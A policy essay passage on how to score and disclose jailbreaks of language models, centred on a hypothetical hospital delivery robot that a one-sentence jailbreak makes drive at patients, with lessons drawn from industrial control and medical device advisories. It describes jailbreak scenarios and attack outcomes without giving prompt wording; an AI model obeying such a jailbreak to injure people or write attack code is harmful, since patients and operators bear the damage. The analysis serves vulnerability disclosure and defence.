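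The reason for tolerating low-uplift jailbreaks also does not apply to robots. Anthropic tolerates searches for easily found vulnerabilities because defenders need those searches. Nobody on a hospital ward benefits from a robot that will drive at people, and patients are in no less danger because other companies' robots will do it too.

CJS can account for physical harm caused by hacking. Anthropic's list of uses that Fable 5 should always refuse includes cyber-physical sabotage, which means interfering with things such as transport or medical devices by digital means. Suppose two attackers each make the delivery robot hit the same patient at the same speed. The first jailbreaks Fable 5 and obtains a working attack on an unknown flaw in the robot's server. The capability gain and the rating could both be high. The second jailbreaks the robot's own model with one sentence, and that jailbreak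 is rated CJS-0.

The uplift score would be above zero if uplift were defined more broadly, as whatever an attacker can do with a jailbroken model beyond what other available tools allow. Anyone on the ward could already injure a patient by pushing a loaded trolley, but they would have to be there. The jailbreak lets the member of staff injure a patient from another floor, perhaps using several robots at once, and other people may mistake the attack for a malfunction.

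This reading works better, but it still compares the jailbreak with the alternatives, so the rating can change even when the model hasn't. If the hospital's robot server also required no login, a flaw Cynerio found in the TUG server, anyone on the network could already steer the robots. The jailbreak would add little, and its rating would fall to near zero. Its rating would rise again once the hospital required a login. The hospital needs to deal with both flaws, but a scale that discounts each one because of the other could rate both low even though the robots are dangerous.

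JEF has a different problem. 0DIN caps the number of vendors at 5 and the number of models at 31. If the jailbreak affects one vendor and one model, can't be turned to other subjects, and gets a fidelity of 1 because the robot does exactly what the attacker wanted, the score is:

10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 3.5

If the tester evaluates only the robot, both shares become 1 and the score is 7.0. It would also be 7.0 if the same wording worked on all 31 models, even if most were chatbots with no body. The danger to the patient is the same in all three cases.

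Even these scores take the method beyond its intended use, because all five of 0DIN's standard tests require text. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements could not pass any of them, so its jailbreak would not earn a bounty. 0DIN also requires a jailbreak to affect at least one model outside xAI's Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, which it considers too willing to break content rules. This rule keeps the bounty programme from paying for easy finds. However, JEF would exclude a jailbreak that affected only those models, even though a hospital whose robot ran on one of them would have more reason to worry.

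CNAS's axes fit the robot best, partly because CNAS refers to dangerous "information or behavior", not just information. Universality is low if the wording produces only this one behaviour. Depth is also low, since one instruction is enough and the robot reaches the person within seconds. Diffusion is at its minimum while only the researcher knows the wording. Unlocks is harder to place because a broken hip is severe, but people can cause one without a robot. The low end of that axis covers results that are mild or already available by other means, and the high end covers severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.

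A low overall result would be reasonable for CNAS's purpose, because the federal government does not need to shut down a model when one hospital's robot is dangerous. But the hospital could not use that result to decide whether to take the robot off the ward.

### Leaving the context to the operator

Anthropic could reply that none of this is a fault in CJS, because a scale with "cyber" in its name is meant for hacking and should not have to rate collisions. The model's developer also can't know whether a customer has connected the model to a customer service page or to a 150 kg robot. The hospital and the integrator do know, and they can use CVSS's environmental metrics and SSVC, which are designed to take the deployment into account.

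Most of that is right. CJS would be unusable for its main purpose if it included the weight of every machine a model might control. A developer that guessed at the worst possible deployment would have the same problem RVSS has with shared software.

However, that reply works only if the hospital hears about the jailbreak, because operators can't add context to a flaw they don't know about. Suppose the researcher reports the delivery robot's jailbreak to the company that developed its model, and the company sorts incoming reports with a scale based on uplift. If it rates the report "informational", the report will probably wait behind everything else, and the company may see no reason to warn the integrators that use its model. In that case, the company has in effect decided by default how much the context matters, without knowing the facts of the deployment.

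Part of this problem comes from the CJS-0 label, which covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has assessed and found harmless but, read literally, would also cover those that cause a kind of harm the scale doesn't measure. Marking the second kind "not rated" would be a small change. For reports that involve a machine, a developer could then give no CJS band and pass the report to the integrator, so that someone who knows the robot's speed and brakes could rate the injury. The developer would still supply what it knows best, such as whether the same wording works on other versions of the model.

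A jailbreak can also need both ratings. If the wording that makes the delivery robot drive at people also makes the underlying model write attack code, the developer should give the jailbreak a CJS band for the code, and the integrator should rate the collision. If the two ratings were combined into one number, readers couldn't tell which problem a new software filter had fixed.

### Developers as their own graders

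Developers that use CJS on their own models are judging how badly their own safeguards failed. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave also objects that developers grade reports by rubrics that outsiders can't properly examine. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Researchers without such contacts are unlikely to be treated better.

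Anthropic has partly addressed that last point by publishing its draft and asking for criticism. The rule that reviewers can raise a band but not lower it also limits a company's freedom to play down a finding. But the company chooses the four scores that set the floor, and under the stopping rule, an analyst's choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain determines whether the other three scores count at all.

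Anthropic defended itself in June by calling the jailbreak narrow, and its scale gives narrow jailbreaks lower scores. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because CNAS and 0DIN, which were not defending Fable 5, also include breadth in their scales.

Software manufacturers also score their own flaws under CVSS, and NIST no longer routinely adds a second score. This is tolerable because a CVSS vector lists the value chosen for each metric, so a researcher who thinks the attacker needs no login can change that value and publish the new score. Developers could let others challenge CJS ratings in the same way by publishing all four scores with each band and naming the tools they used as the baseline for capability gain. In June, that might have narrowed the argument from whether the jailbreak was serious to whether some other model could already do the same thing, which a third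 party could have tested.

CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, rather than developers, to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The two agencies would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and authorize publication. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The government's response would depend on the severity rating, ranging from asking for a patch, to restricting the model to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

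An agency that can reproduce a jailbreak has better evidence than a verbal report, and it loses no sales by calling the flaw severe. But it may have other interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so if that dispute were repeated, the government would be scoring a flaw it had already acted on. Publishing the individual scores would be as useful a check on an agency as on a company.

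Neither agency is an obvious choice for rating a robot. Reproducing the delivery robot's jailbreak takes a robot, a corridor and someone who can measure a braking distance, and the integrator is the organization most likely to have all three. But the integrator has a commercial reason to rate the flaw low, since it might have to fit speed limiters to every robot it has sold if the rating is high. If the model's developer has already rated the same jailbreak CJS-0, the integrator can cite that rating to the hospital as a reason to do nothing.

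## What industrial control systems show about flaws without patches

Power stations, water utilities and factories often face the same problem as a hospital whose robot has a flaw that nobody can soon remove. Their machinery runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers do much of this work. These small, rugged computers read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Many of them execute any correctly formed command they receive over the network, whoever sent it. Their manufacturers designed them this way, so there is often no coding mistake to correct.

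### Why plants patch late or never

Modbus, a protocol that industrial machines commonly use to exchange commands, has no authentication, according to The Register's *What to do about inherent security flaws in critical infrastructure?* (2022), so a controller that uses it does not check who sent a command. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying in February 2026 that secure versions of such protocols have been available for more than two decades, although the industry has not widely adopted them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of downtime among the obstacles. A plant can instead "wrap" the old protocol by adding a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network, but this does not protect traffic beyond the gateway.

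Even after a manufacturer releases a patch, it can take years to reach the machine. According to *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023), the equipment maker and the system integrator first test and approve the patch. The plant's engineers then back up the old software and settings and work out which other machines need an upgrade to stay compatible. Installation may have to wait for a planned shutdown that is months away. The survey *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) adds that plants often keep controllers and Windows XP workstations in service after the vendor has stopped supporting them, so known flaws in them are never fixed. Replacing the model in a delivery robot would involve similar work, because the integrator would have to retest how the robot drives with the new version.

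Some patches are also not worth applying. Wetzels and Hassanien describe a device in an electrical substation that opens and closes circuit breakers through a protocol with no login. A flaw in the device's web server also lets an attacker operate the breakers. Fixing it would achieve almost nothing, since the attacker can already do this through the protocol. A flaw that disables the device until someone restarts it by hand is more urgent, because it causes a longer outage than an attacker could cause through the protocol.

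### What an advisory says when there is no fix

The US government's ICS-CERT, now part of CISA, began publishing advisories on industrial control systems in 2010. The security company Forescout (2026) counts 3,637 of them through January 2026, covering products from 689 vendors. Of the advisories, 178 concern medical devices, which have their own regulator. The annual number rose from 67 in 2011, the first full year, to a record 508 in 2025.

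A normal advisory lists the affected versions and gives each flaw a CVE number and a score, as the one on the TUG robots' server does. When there is no fix, the notice has to serve a different purpose. CISA's January 2012 alert *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* names six product lines from five manufacturers but gives no version numbers. ICS-CERT had not yet confirmed the flaws, so the alert reports only that they "purportedly" include backdoors and weak authentication, and that an attacker could take control of a device and halt the process it runs.

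Most of the alert's practical advice is about compensating measures, which lower the risk without removing the flaw. It recommends that operators keep controllers off the internet, put them behind firewalls, separate them from the office network, and use a secure connection for remote access. It also recommends analysing the impact of a defensive measure before taking it. This is sensible because a badly chosen firewall rule could block a legitimate command and stop production.

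### Project Basecamp

ICS-CERT had to issue that alert in a hurry because the researchers had not warned the agency or the manufacturers in advance. The security firm Digital Bond presented the results of Project Basecamp at its conference on 19 January 2012. According to Digital Bond's *PLC Security*, six researchers examined six controllers and similar devices and found backdoors, poorly stored passwords and ways to change the firmware.

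They also released working attacks. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced the first, which targeted a General Electric controller and was an add-on to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and breaking into systems. The project's leader, Wightman (2012), published more on February 14.

Digital Bond's founder, Dale Peterson, said that such attacks had been hard to demonstrate to a plant manager. SecurityWeek quotes him as hoping that security staff with working tools would "prod vendors to add basic security measures" after decades of neglect. The Department of Homeland Security thought the project would do more harm than good, and ICS-CERT warned that the add-ons could let less skilled people attack the controllers. On the same day, Tenable (2012) released tools that defenders could use to detect the insecure settings on a plant's network.

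Peterson wanted to embarrass the manufacturers, but Chemical Facility Security News (2012) complained that most of the discussion was about his decision to publish.

The equipment changed slowly. A decade later, *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 product families from ten manufacturers and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family. None of the systems used digital signatures to verify control programs, so a controller could not distinguish a genuine program from an attacker's. Schneider Electric, one of the Basecamp manufacturers, had by then added authentication to a protocol for its Modicon controllers and revised the design several times, but Wetzels and Hassanien found that it was still insecure. Basecamp may have helped to start that work, but publishing attacks did not produce secure controllers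 within ten years.

### OT:ICEFALL and the argument over CVEs

The 45 product families were part of OT:ICEFALL, a Forescout project. In June 2022 Forescout announced 56 flaws, most of which resulted from design choices. Nine involved protocols with no authentication, and many others involved logins that did not work properly. Seventy-four per cent of the affected product families had some form of security certification. CISA (2022) responded with advisories that set out baseline measures for reducing the risk.

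Several manufacturers denied that the reported problems were vulnerabilities. Wetzels and colleagues say that Yokogawa refused a CVE number for controllers that accept unsigned firmware, and that Emerson rejected five reported issues and issued no advisories for them. The researchers accepted the manufacturer's view in fewer than five cases. In more than ten others, the two sides never agreed, and the researchers published anyway. When a manufacturer would not acknowledge an issue, operators got a public CVE with no guidance on how to address it.

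Ron Fabela of the industrial security firm SynSaber thought that CVEs for insecure design were "bad for the industry". He told The Register that a new CVE creates work, especially for regulated operators, who have to search scattered sites for the product, review the issue internally, respond to CISA and draw up a plan. With an insecure protocol, they may do all this and then find there is no patch to install. He said Modbus alone could generate thousands of CVEs.

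Forescout replied that to protect a product, an operator has to know how it is insecure, not just that it is, and that the industry uses CVEs to keep track. Wetzels and colleagues add that a plant might reasonably spend its time on minor bugs that have CVEs and neglect serious design flaws that do not.

Fabela is right about the cost, particularly for a weakness shared by every product that uses a protocol. But the history of ProConOS, software that runs the control programs in many manufacturers' controllers, shows what can happen when identifiers are incomplete. A 2014 CVE linked a ProConOS flaw to only one manufacturer, Phoenix Contact. Someone later found the same flaw in Yokogawa's controllers, and it received a second CVE in 2016 that did not mention the first. Wetzels and colleagues list products from 13 manufacturers, including the robot makers KUKA and Yaskawa, that may be at risk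 because they use ProConOS or its protocols. For a related flaw, the researchers requested one CVE to cover every affected manufacturer.

The same problem arises when several integrators build the same language model into their robots. If one integrator learns of a jailbreak and files it under its own robot's name, the others may never connect it with their robots. An identifier attached to the shared model would let them make that connection, but Cisco Talos notes that CVE data do not currently capture jailbreaks.

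MITRE's CWE catalogue assigns identifiers to types of flaw rather than individual flaws, and one part of it now covers industrial weaknesses that the catalogue had traditionally left out. This answers some of Fabela's objection, because one entry can describe missing authentication for every product that lacks it. But an operator still needs a list of those products, so the two kinds of identifier work best together.

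### How good the advisories are

An advisory without a patch is useful only if the rest of it is correct. Dragos, an industrial security company, checks public advisories each year. In a February 2026 press release, it reported that 26 per cent of advisories in 2025 contained neither a patch nor any other mitigation from the vendor. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* gives the figure as 25 per cent.

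The company's figures for wrong CVSS scores differ more. The press release says 25 per cent of vulnerabilities from ICS-CERT and the US National Vulnerability Database had incorrect scores, while briefing slides, Dragos (2026), say 15 per cent of the vulnerabilities Dragos assessed did. The two figures may refer to different sets of flaws. According to the slides, 64 per cent of the corrected scores were more severe than the originals and 31 per cent were less severe, so an operator who trusts the published score is more likely to underestimate a flaw than overestimate it.

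Dragos had to supply mitigations for 52 per cent of advisories because the vendor had not. This is about twice the share that had neither a patch nor a mitigation, which suggests that many advisories offered only a patch. Such an advisory is little help to a plant that cannot shut down until spring to install the patch. Dragos thought that only 2 or 3 per cent of the vulnerabilities needed immediate action, and that 71 per cent could wait for compensating measures or the next scheduled maintenance.

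Other counts show how often operators can't simply install a patch. According to *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release in Weekly Voice about a report by the security firm EmberOT and its partners, 45 per cent of advisories from 2024 and 2025 recommended a hardware upgrade. Another 7.5 per cent concerned end-of-life products that would not receive a fix.

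CISA also covers a shrinking share of the flaws. Forescout found that, among industrial vulnerabilities published directly by manufacturers and emergency response teams, 22 per cent of those from 2025 had a CISA advisory, down from 58 per cent in 2024. During OT:ICEFALL, Wetzels and colleagues saw small disagreements about CVSS scores or mitigation steps delay some advisories for months. With a robot jailbreak, for which the score could reasonably be 6.8 or 8.1, a coordinator would do better to publish the mitigation steps first and agree on the score later.

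### Do such advisories help attackers?

Manufacturers usually argue that announcing a flaw before there is a patch increases the risk. Wetzels and colleagues reply that the flaw is in the product whether or not anyone announces it. That is true, but an attacker has to know about the flaw to exploit it, and there is some evidence that publication helps attackers.

One piece of evidence is how quickly exploits follow disclosure. In 2025 the median time from disclosure of a vulnerability to a public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, far shorter than many plants' wait for a shutdown. Dragos found that a group it calls SYLVANITE was exploiting flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products within 48 hours of their disclosure. Guidance from CISA and its partners, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), warns that attackers target particular OT products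 rather than organizations. An advisory that names a vulnerable product could therefore help them choose targets. Ready-made attack code is the most obvious help. Wetzels and Hassanien say that opportunistic attackers have used industrial add-ons for Metasploit, which supports ICS-CERT's warning about Basecamp.

The history of one flaw in Siemens' protective relays, which guard electrical equipment, can be used to argue for or against withholding technical details. The flaw became public in July 2015 without them. In May 2016 a presentation at a Moscow conference gave the details, and a 17-year-old used the flaw in a hacking contest there against a model substation. Attackers used it that December in an operation known as Industroyer. Withholding the details may have delayed an attack, as Wetzels and Hassanien suggest, but nobody has shown that the attackers learned anything from the talk.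 They also did not need a Metasploit version, which did not appear until March 2018.

Attackers seem to ignore most of the flaws listed in advisories. EmberOT and its partners found that only 29 of 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The true number of exploited flaws is probably higher, because some attacks on plants go unnoticed. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46 per cent of its assessments.

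For insecure design, secrecy offers even less protection. Forescout's engineers needed between one day and two weeks to decipher a single undocumented protocol. Modbus was never secret, and anyone could learn from a manual that it lacks authentication. In 2022 Wightman, by then at Dragos, told The Register that he saw no widespread abuse of these protocols, even though some of the flaws had been well known for years. That has since changed somewhat. Dragos reports that politically motivated hackers targeted open protocols, including Modbus, in 2025.

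Keeping flaws secret can also do harm. Dragos' *Launched* describes several cases in which Dragos told vendors about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere.

None of this is a proper test, which would compare similar flaws with and without an advisory. The evidence that publication helps attackers is strongest for working attack code and technical details, and much weaker for a notice of what could happen and how to limit the damage.

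### What carries over to robots

An insecure protocol resembles a jailbreak because the flaw lies in how the system normally works. A controller without authentication follows any valid command, and a model that interprets free-form instructions will follow some that it should refuse. But the two differ in ways that affect what an advisory can say:

| | Protocol without authentication | Robot jailbreak |
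|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attack | Works every time | May work in only 20 of 100 trials |
| Affected versions | The manufacturer can list them | Known only for versions that someone has tested |
| Safer replacement | Exists, but is costly to install | No known model refuses every harmful request |
| Isolating the network | Keeps outsiders' commands away | Does not stop a member of staff or a spoken order |
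| Checking one's own equipment | A scanner can look for the missing login | Someone has to try the jailbreak |

An advisory for the delivery robot could still follow the 2012 alert quite closely. It would name the robot and the model version that the researcher tested, and say that other versions are untested and could also be affected. It would report that the jailbreak succeeded in 20 of 100 trials, describe the test conditions, and say that a collision could break a patient's hip.

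The compensating measures would have to change. More than 80 per cent of the official guidance that EmberOT and its partners reviewed concerned dividing networks, and less than 1 per cent concerned checking the content of commands. A firewall does not stop an attacker who is a staff member with a valid login. The hospital needs measures that limit what the robot can do after the model has gone wrong, such as the speed limiter. Some controllers have a comparable protection, a physical switch that must be turned before anyone can change the program. Only 17 per cent of the devices that Wetzels and colleagues examined had separate settings for running and programming, and even these could be attacked during maintenance.

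The advisory should also not call the flaw fixed just because the reported wording no longer works. Wetzels and Hassanien found that manufacturers often tested a patch only against the researcher's demonstration, so the patch blocked that attack but left its cause in place. Emerson replaced one insecure login method twice, and both replacements were also insecure.

A jailbreak is in one respect easier to announce than a protocol flaw, because an advisory can describe what the jailbroken robot does without revealing the wording of the prompt. Announcing that a protocol has no authentication reveals most of the attack. Withholding the wording gives limited protection if another wording that works is easy to find. It also prevents hospitals from checking their own robots the way Tenable's tools let plants check their controllers, so the integrator would have to test each model version for them.

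Telling operators before the public is a sound idea, but the industrial record supports it only indirectly. Forescout gave manufacturers 103 days' notice of OT:ICEFALL. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, warned utilities on the day of publication in *OT/ICS Cybersecurity* (2022). By Wetzels and Hassanien's count, manufacturers then took another 75 days on average to issue their own advisories. That average includes two Schneider Electric advisories for flaws that Forescout was still withholding at the company's request. Without them, the average falls to 33 days, during which operators often had no guidance from the manufacturer about a public flaw. CISA's advisories, the first of which came within hours, filled part of the gap.

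Early notice would be more useful to a hospital than to most industrial plants, because a hospital can slow a robot down or take it off a ward the same day. The integrator knows which hospitals bought the robot and can contact them directly, as Aethon did with its TUG customers. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but the early notice can leave out the jailbreak's wording, which a hospital does not need in order to limit its robots to 0.5 metres per second.

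## What medical devices show about flaws that can injure

A hospital that learns of a dangerous flaw in a delivery robot can park the robot and have nurses carry the medicines. It has fewer options with a pump feeding a drug into a patient's vein, and fewer still with a pacemaker, because the patient may need the machine to stay alive. The FDA has been warning about security flaws in medical devices since 2013. Four of its cases had quite different remedies.

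### The Symbiq pump, 2015

Hospira's Symbiq was a computerized pump that delivered drugs to hospital patients. In May 2014 the researcher Billy Rios told the Department of Homeland Security about flaws in a different Hospira pump, the PCA3, and advised Hospira to check its other models. According to Threatpost's *Many Drug Pumps Open to Variety of Security Flaws*, Rios heard five months later that the company was "not interested in verifying that other pumps are vulnerable". Another researcher, Jeremy Richards, made the PCA3 flaws public in April 2015. Rios then bought more Hospira pumps and found that several, including the Symbiq, ran identical communications software.

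In June, ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015) listed flaws that scored up to 10.0 under CVSS version 2. Its main advice was to close unused network ports. A second advisory, CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), went onto a restricted portal on 23 June, before its public release. It described how an attacker could combine a new flaw with the earlier ones to control the Symbiq remotely. The new flaw scored only 7.1 because the analysts counted only damage to integrity, such as a changed dose. The same formula would have given 9.3 if the flaw had also exposed all the pump's data and shut the pump down, though both would matter less to the patient than a wrong dose.

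The FDA responded to the second advisory much more strongly than one would expect from the scores. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (31 July 2015), it urged hospitals to stop using the pump and move to alternatives as soon as possible, because an intruder could change the dose. Hospira had confirmed the flaw, but neither the company nor the FDA knew of any harm to a patient or any intrusion at a hospital.

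The decision was less disruptive than it would have been for a newer product, because Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq and had stopped making it by July 2015. But hospitals could not replace every pump immediately, and following the interim advice to disconnect them from the network meant exchanging the risk of an attack for the risk of typing mistakes. A disconnected pump no longer receives updates to its drug library, which holds the dose limits for each drug. Staff have to enter the updates by hand, which the FDA warned was "prone to entry error".

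### The St. Jude pacemakers, 2016 to 2017

Unlike Rios, who had gone to the government first, the security company MedSec took its research to an investment firm, Muddy Waters. Muddy Waters is a short seller, so it makes money when a company's share price falls. In August 2016 it used MedSec's research in a report alleging that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. St. Jude disputed the findings and sued for defamation.

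The FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in January 2017, which lent the report some validity (Fornell, 2017). Abbott, which acquired St. Jude that month, released a patch for the bedside transmitters that relay data from the implants, then an update for the pacemakers themselves in August. Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reports that Abbott later settled with Muddy Waters. In April 2018, Abbott extended the update to defibrillators.

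When Muddy Waters published its report on the pacemakers, patients learned that their implants might be vulnerable months before anyone could offer them a remedy, and the short seller's profit gave St. Jude a reason to dismiss findings that turned out to be right. But Rios's private report about Hospira's pumps took 14 months to lead to the FDA's advice on the Symbiq, while the pacemaker update arrived 12 months after the Muddy Waters report. Two cases cannot establish which route is faster, but they are evidence that a private report does not guarantee a quick response.

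CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) scored three flaws. The highest-scoring, at 7.5, let a nearby attacker bypass the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands. The second let an attacker drain the battery with repeated wake-up signals. It scored 5.3, in the Medium band, although a pacemaker with a flat battery cannot pace a heart. The third, which exposed patient information, scored 3.1.

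Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, called the risk "unacceptable". The agency approved Abbott's update and classed it as a recall, a term the FDA also uses for correcting a device where it is, so patients did not have to return their pacemakers. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes this as the first FDA recall over a cybersecurity risk. It covered about 465,000 people in the United States, and the FDA knew of no patient harmed by a hacker.

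### When the fix can injure

To install the update, a doctor or technician places a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker runs in a backup mode with a fixed rhythm. Most patients would hardly notice, but FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* gave failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column applies them to all 465,000 patients:

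| What goes wrong | Rate | Patients affected if everyone updates |
|---|---|---|
| The update does not finish and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

If loss of function were the only harm, and equally bad whether the update or an attack caused it, a patient would benefit from the update only if it reduced the chance of a disabling attack by more than 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* reported in October 2017 that Steven Zweibel, a heart specialist at Hartford Hospital, put the chance of a hack at "one-in-a-billion". That is about 30,000 times lower than the threshold. His hospital was not recommending the update, and neither was the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill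 Cornell.

The weak part of this argument is the one-in-a-billion figure, because nobody had measured the chance of an attack, and the absence of known attacks does not justify such a precise estimate. The comparison also leaves out where the failure happens. A pacemaker that fails during an update fails in front of medical staff, while an attack could happen where there are none, such as on a bus. Abbott's advisers recommended that patients who depend on constant pacing have the update in a facility with a temporary pacemaker ready. Schwartz cautioned doctors against assuming that the risk of hacking was too low to justify the update, but said the FDA was in no position to require patients to have it.

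Not all patients got the chance to weigh this for themselves. John Mandrola, a cardiologist in Louisville, said he would discuss the update only with patients who asked. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York, also thought an attack unlikely but had the update anyway, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry", and his pacemaker was fine. By that October the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none of which mentioned serious harm. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25 per cent of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

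The clearest injury came later, from a fix that was only half installed. Abbott patched nearly all of the bedside transmitters in active use remotely, but defibrillators needed a clinic visit. Only 24 per cent of eligible defibrillators had the new firmware when *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022) reported the case of a woman whose defibrillator had shocked her twice. Her transmitter had the patch but her defibrillator did not. The two connected and disconnected several times in a short period, which the defibrillator treated as a possible cyberattack. It switched to a backup mode that shocks any heart rhythm faster than 146 beats per minute. She had a condition that sometimes took her heart rate above 150, so the shocks were probably unnecessary.

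A defence against hackers had apparently hurt a patient who had not been hacked. Hers was the first reported case, but almost three-quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatch. Robots could develop a similar mismatch, because a developer may update the model on a server overnight, while the robot's controller may not be updated until a technician visits months later. An integrator may have tested the new model with the new controller but never with the old one that most hospitals are still using.

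### The Medtronic pumps, 2019

Medtronic could not offer an update for its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps, which communicated wirelessly with other equipment. Someone nearby could connect to a pump and change how much insulin it delivered. Outside researchers, including Rios, had reported the weakness to the company. Medtronic recalled the pumps on 27 June 2019, and the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security issued notices the same day (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps*).

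Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* quotes the FDA as saying that Medtronic was "unable to adequately update" the pumps. The company provided alternative pumps with better protection. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to a patient, but Becker's Hospital Review quotes Schwartz as calling the risk of harm "significant" if nobody dealt with the flaw. As with the Symbiq, this judgement was based on what a wrong dose could do to a patient.

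Replacement was feasible partly because a patient can swap an insulin pump without surgery, and partly because few patients were involved. Medtronic had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the pumps, though it still had to work with distributors to find others.

The FDA did not choose this remedy for every Medtronic flaw. In March 2019, according to its *Cybersecurity* page of alerts, it advised patients with certain Medtronic heart implants to keep using them as normal despite a flaw in the wireless link. A newer line of insulin pumps, the MiniMed 600 series, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit only from nearby and while the pump was pairing with other equipment. In 2022 Medtronic sent those users instructions rather than new pumps. The agency and the company could scale the response to how hard the attack was, how badly it could hurt someone and how much the remedy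 would burden the patient.

### The Contec monitors, 2025

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. An anonymous researcher reported flaws in it to CISA, which worked with the Chinese manufacturer on a fix. Contec sent CISA one patch on 9 November 2024 and another on 17 December. While checking them, CISA's team noticed that the monitor tried to contact an internet address registered to a university, and that it could download files from there and run them without verifying them. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) explains why the second patch failed to stop this. Contec had removed a command that switched on the monitor's network connection at startup, but the suspect code switched the connection back on.

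CISA and the FDA disclosed flaws in the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor on 30 January 2025, when no working patch was available. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025) scores the worst flaw, which could let an attacker run code on the monitor, at 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. The leak of patient data scores 5.9 under 3.1 and 8.2 under 4.0. CISA also warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's condition. The 4.0 vectors don't reflect that risk, because they all rate damage beyond the monitor as "None".

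In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA told hospital staff to stop using the monitor if they relied on remote monitoring. Otherwise, they should unplug the network cable, switch off any wireless connection and watch the screen in person. On 2 July Contec released a patch that removed the monitor's networking. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths.

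The security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor" in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* (2025), which points out that Contec's manuals list the address and tell hospitals to give it to a server on their own network. Claroty concluded that the cause was most likely bad design rather than spying, and that this affects how urgently hospitals should act. Intent does affect the likelihood of an attack, since a deliberate backdoor has someone waiting to use it, but it doesn't change how badly a patient could be hurt. Claroty still advised hospitals to block the address. Its researchers had demonstrated an attack through the same design at a conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warnings.

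### The rules that followed

Much of the FDA's present approach comes from FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which it issued between the Muddy Waters report and the pacemaker update. The guidance is not binding, but it gives manufacturers a reason to disclose. A company that corrects a device to reduce a health risk normally has to report the correction to the FDA. For an "uncontrolled" cybersecurity risk, the category from the agency's matrix of exploitability and harm, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce that duty if the company meets four conditions:

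- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, gives them interim measures and has a plan for a remedy.
- Within 60 days, it tests the remedy and distributes it, bringing the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
- It belongs to an organization through which companies share information about vulnerabilities, and takes an active part.

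The second and third conditions separate the warning from the remedy, so customers can learn of the flaw before a patch is ready. The deadlines are ambitious. Contec released its final patch 153 days after the public notice and nearly eight months after sending CISA its first attempt. For a robot jailbreak, a manufacturer could meet the third condition with a speed limiter, even though the jailbreak would still work.

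Congress made some of this compulsory for new products in Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and be able to supply patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

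The FDA reads the definition of "cyber device" broadly. It issued new guidance on section 524B in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* calls the definition "expansive". A USB port can be enough to qualify a product, since someone could use it to connect the product to the internet. The agency reissued the guidance in 2026, but the statutory duties stayed the same.

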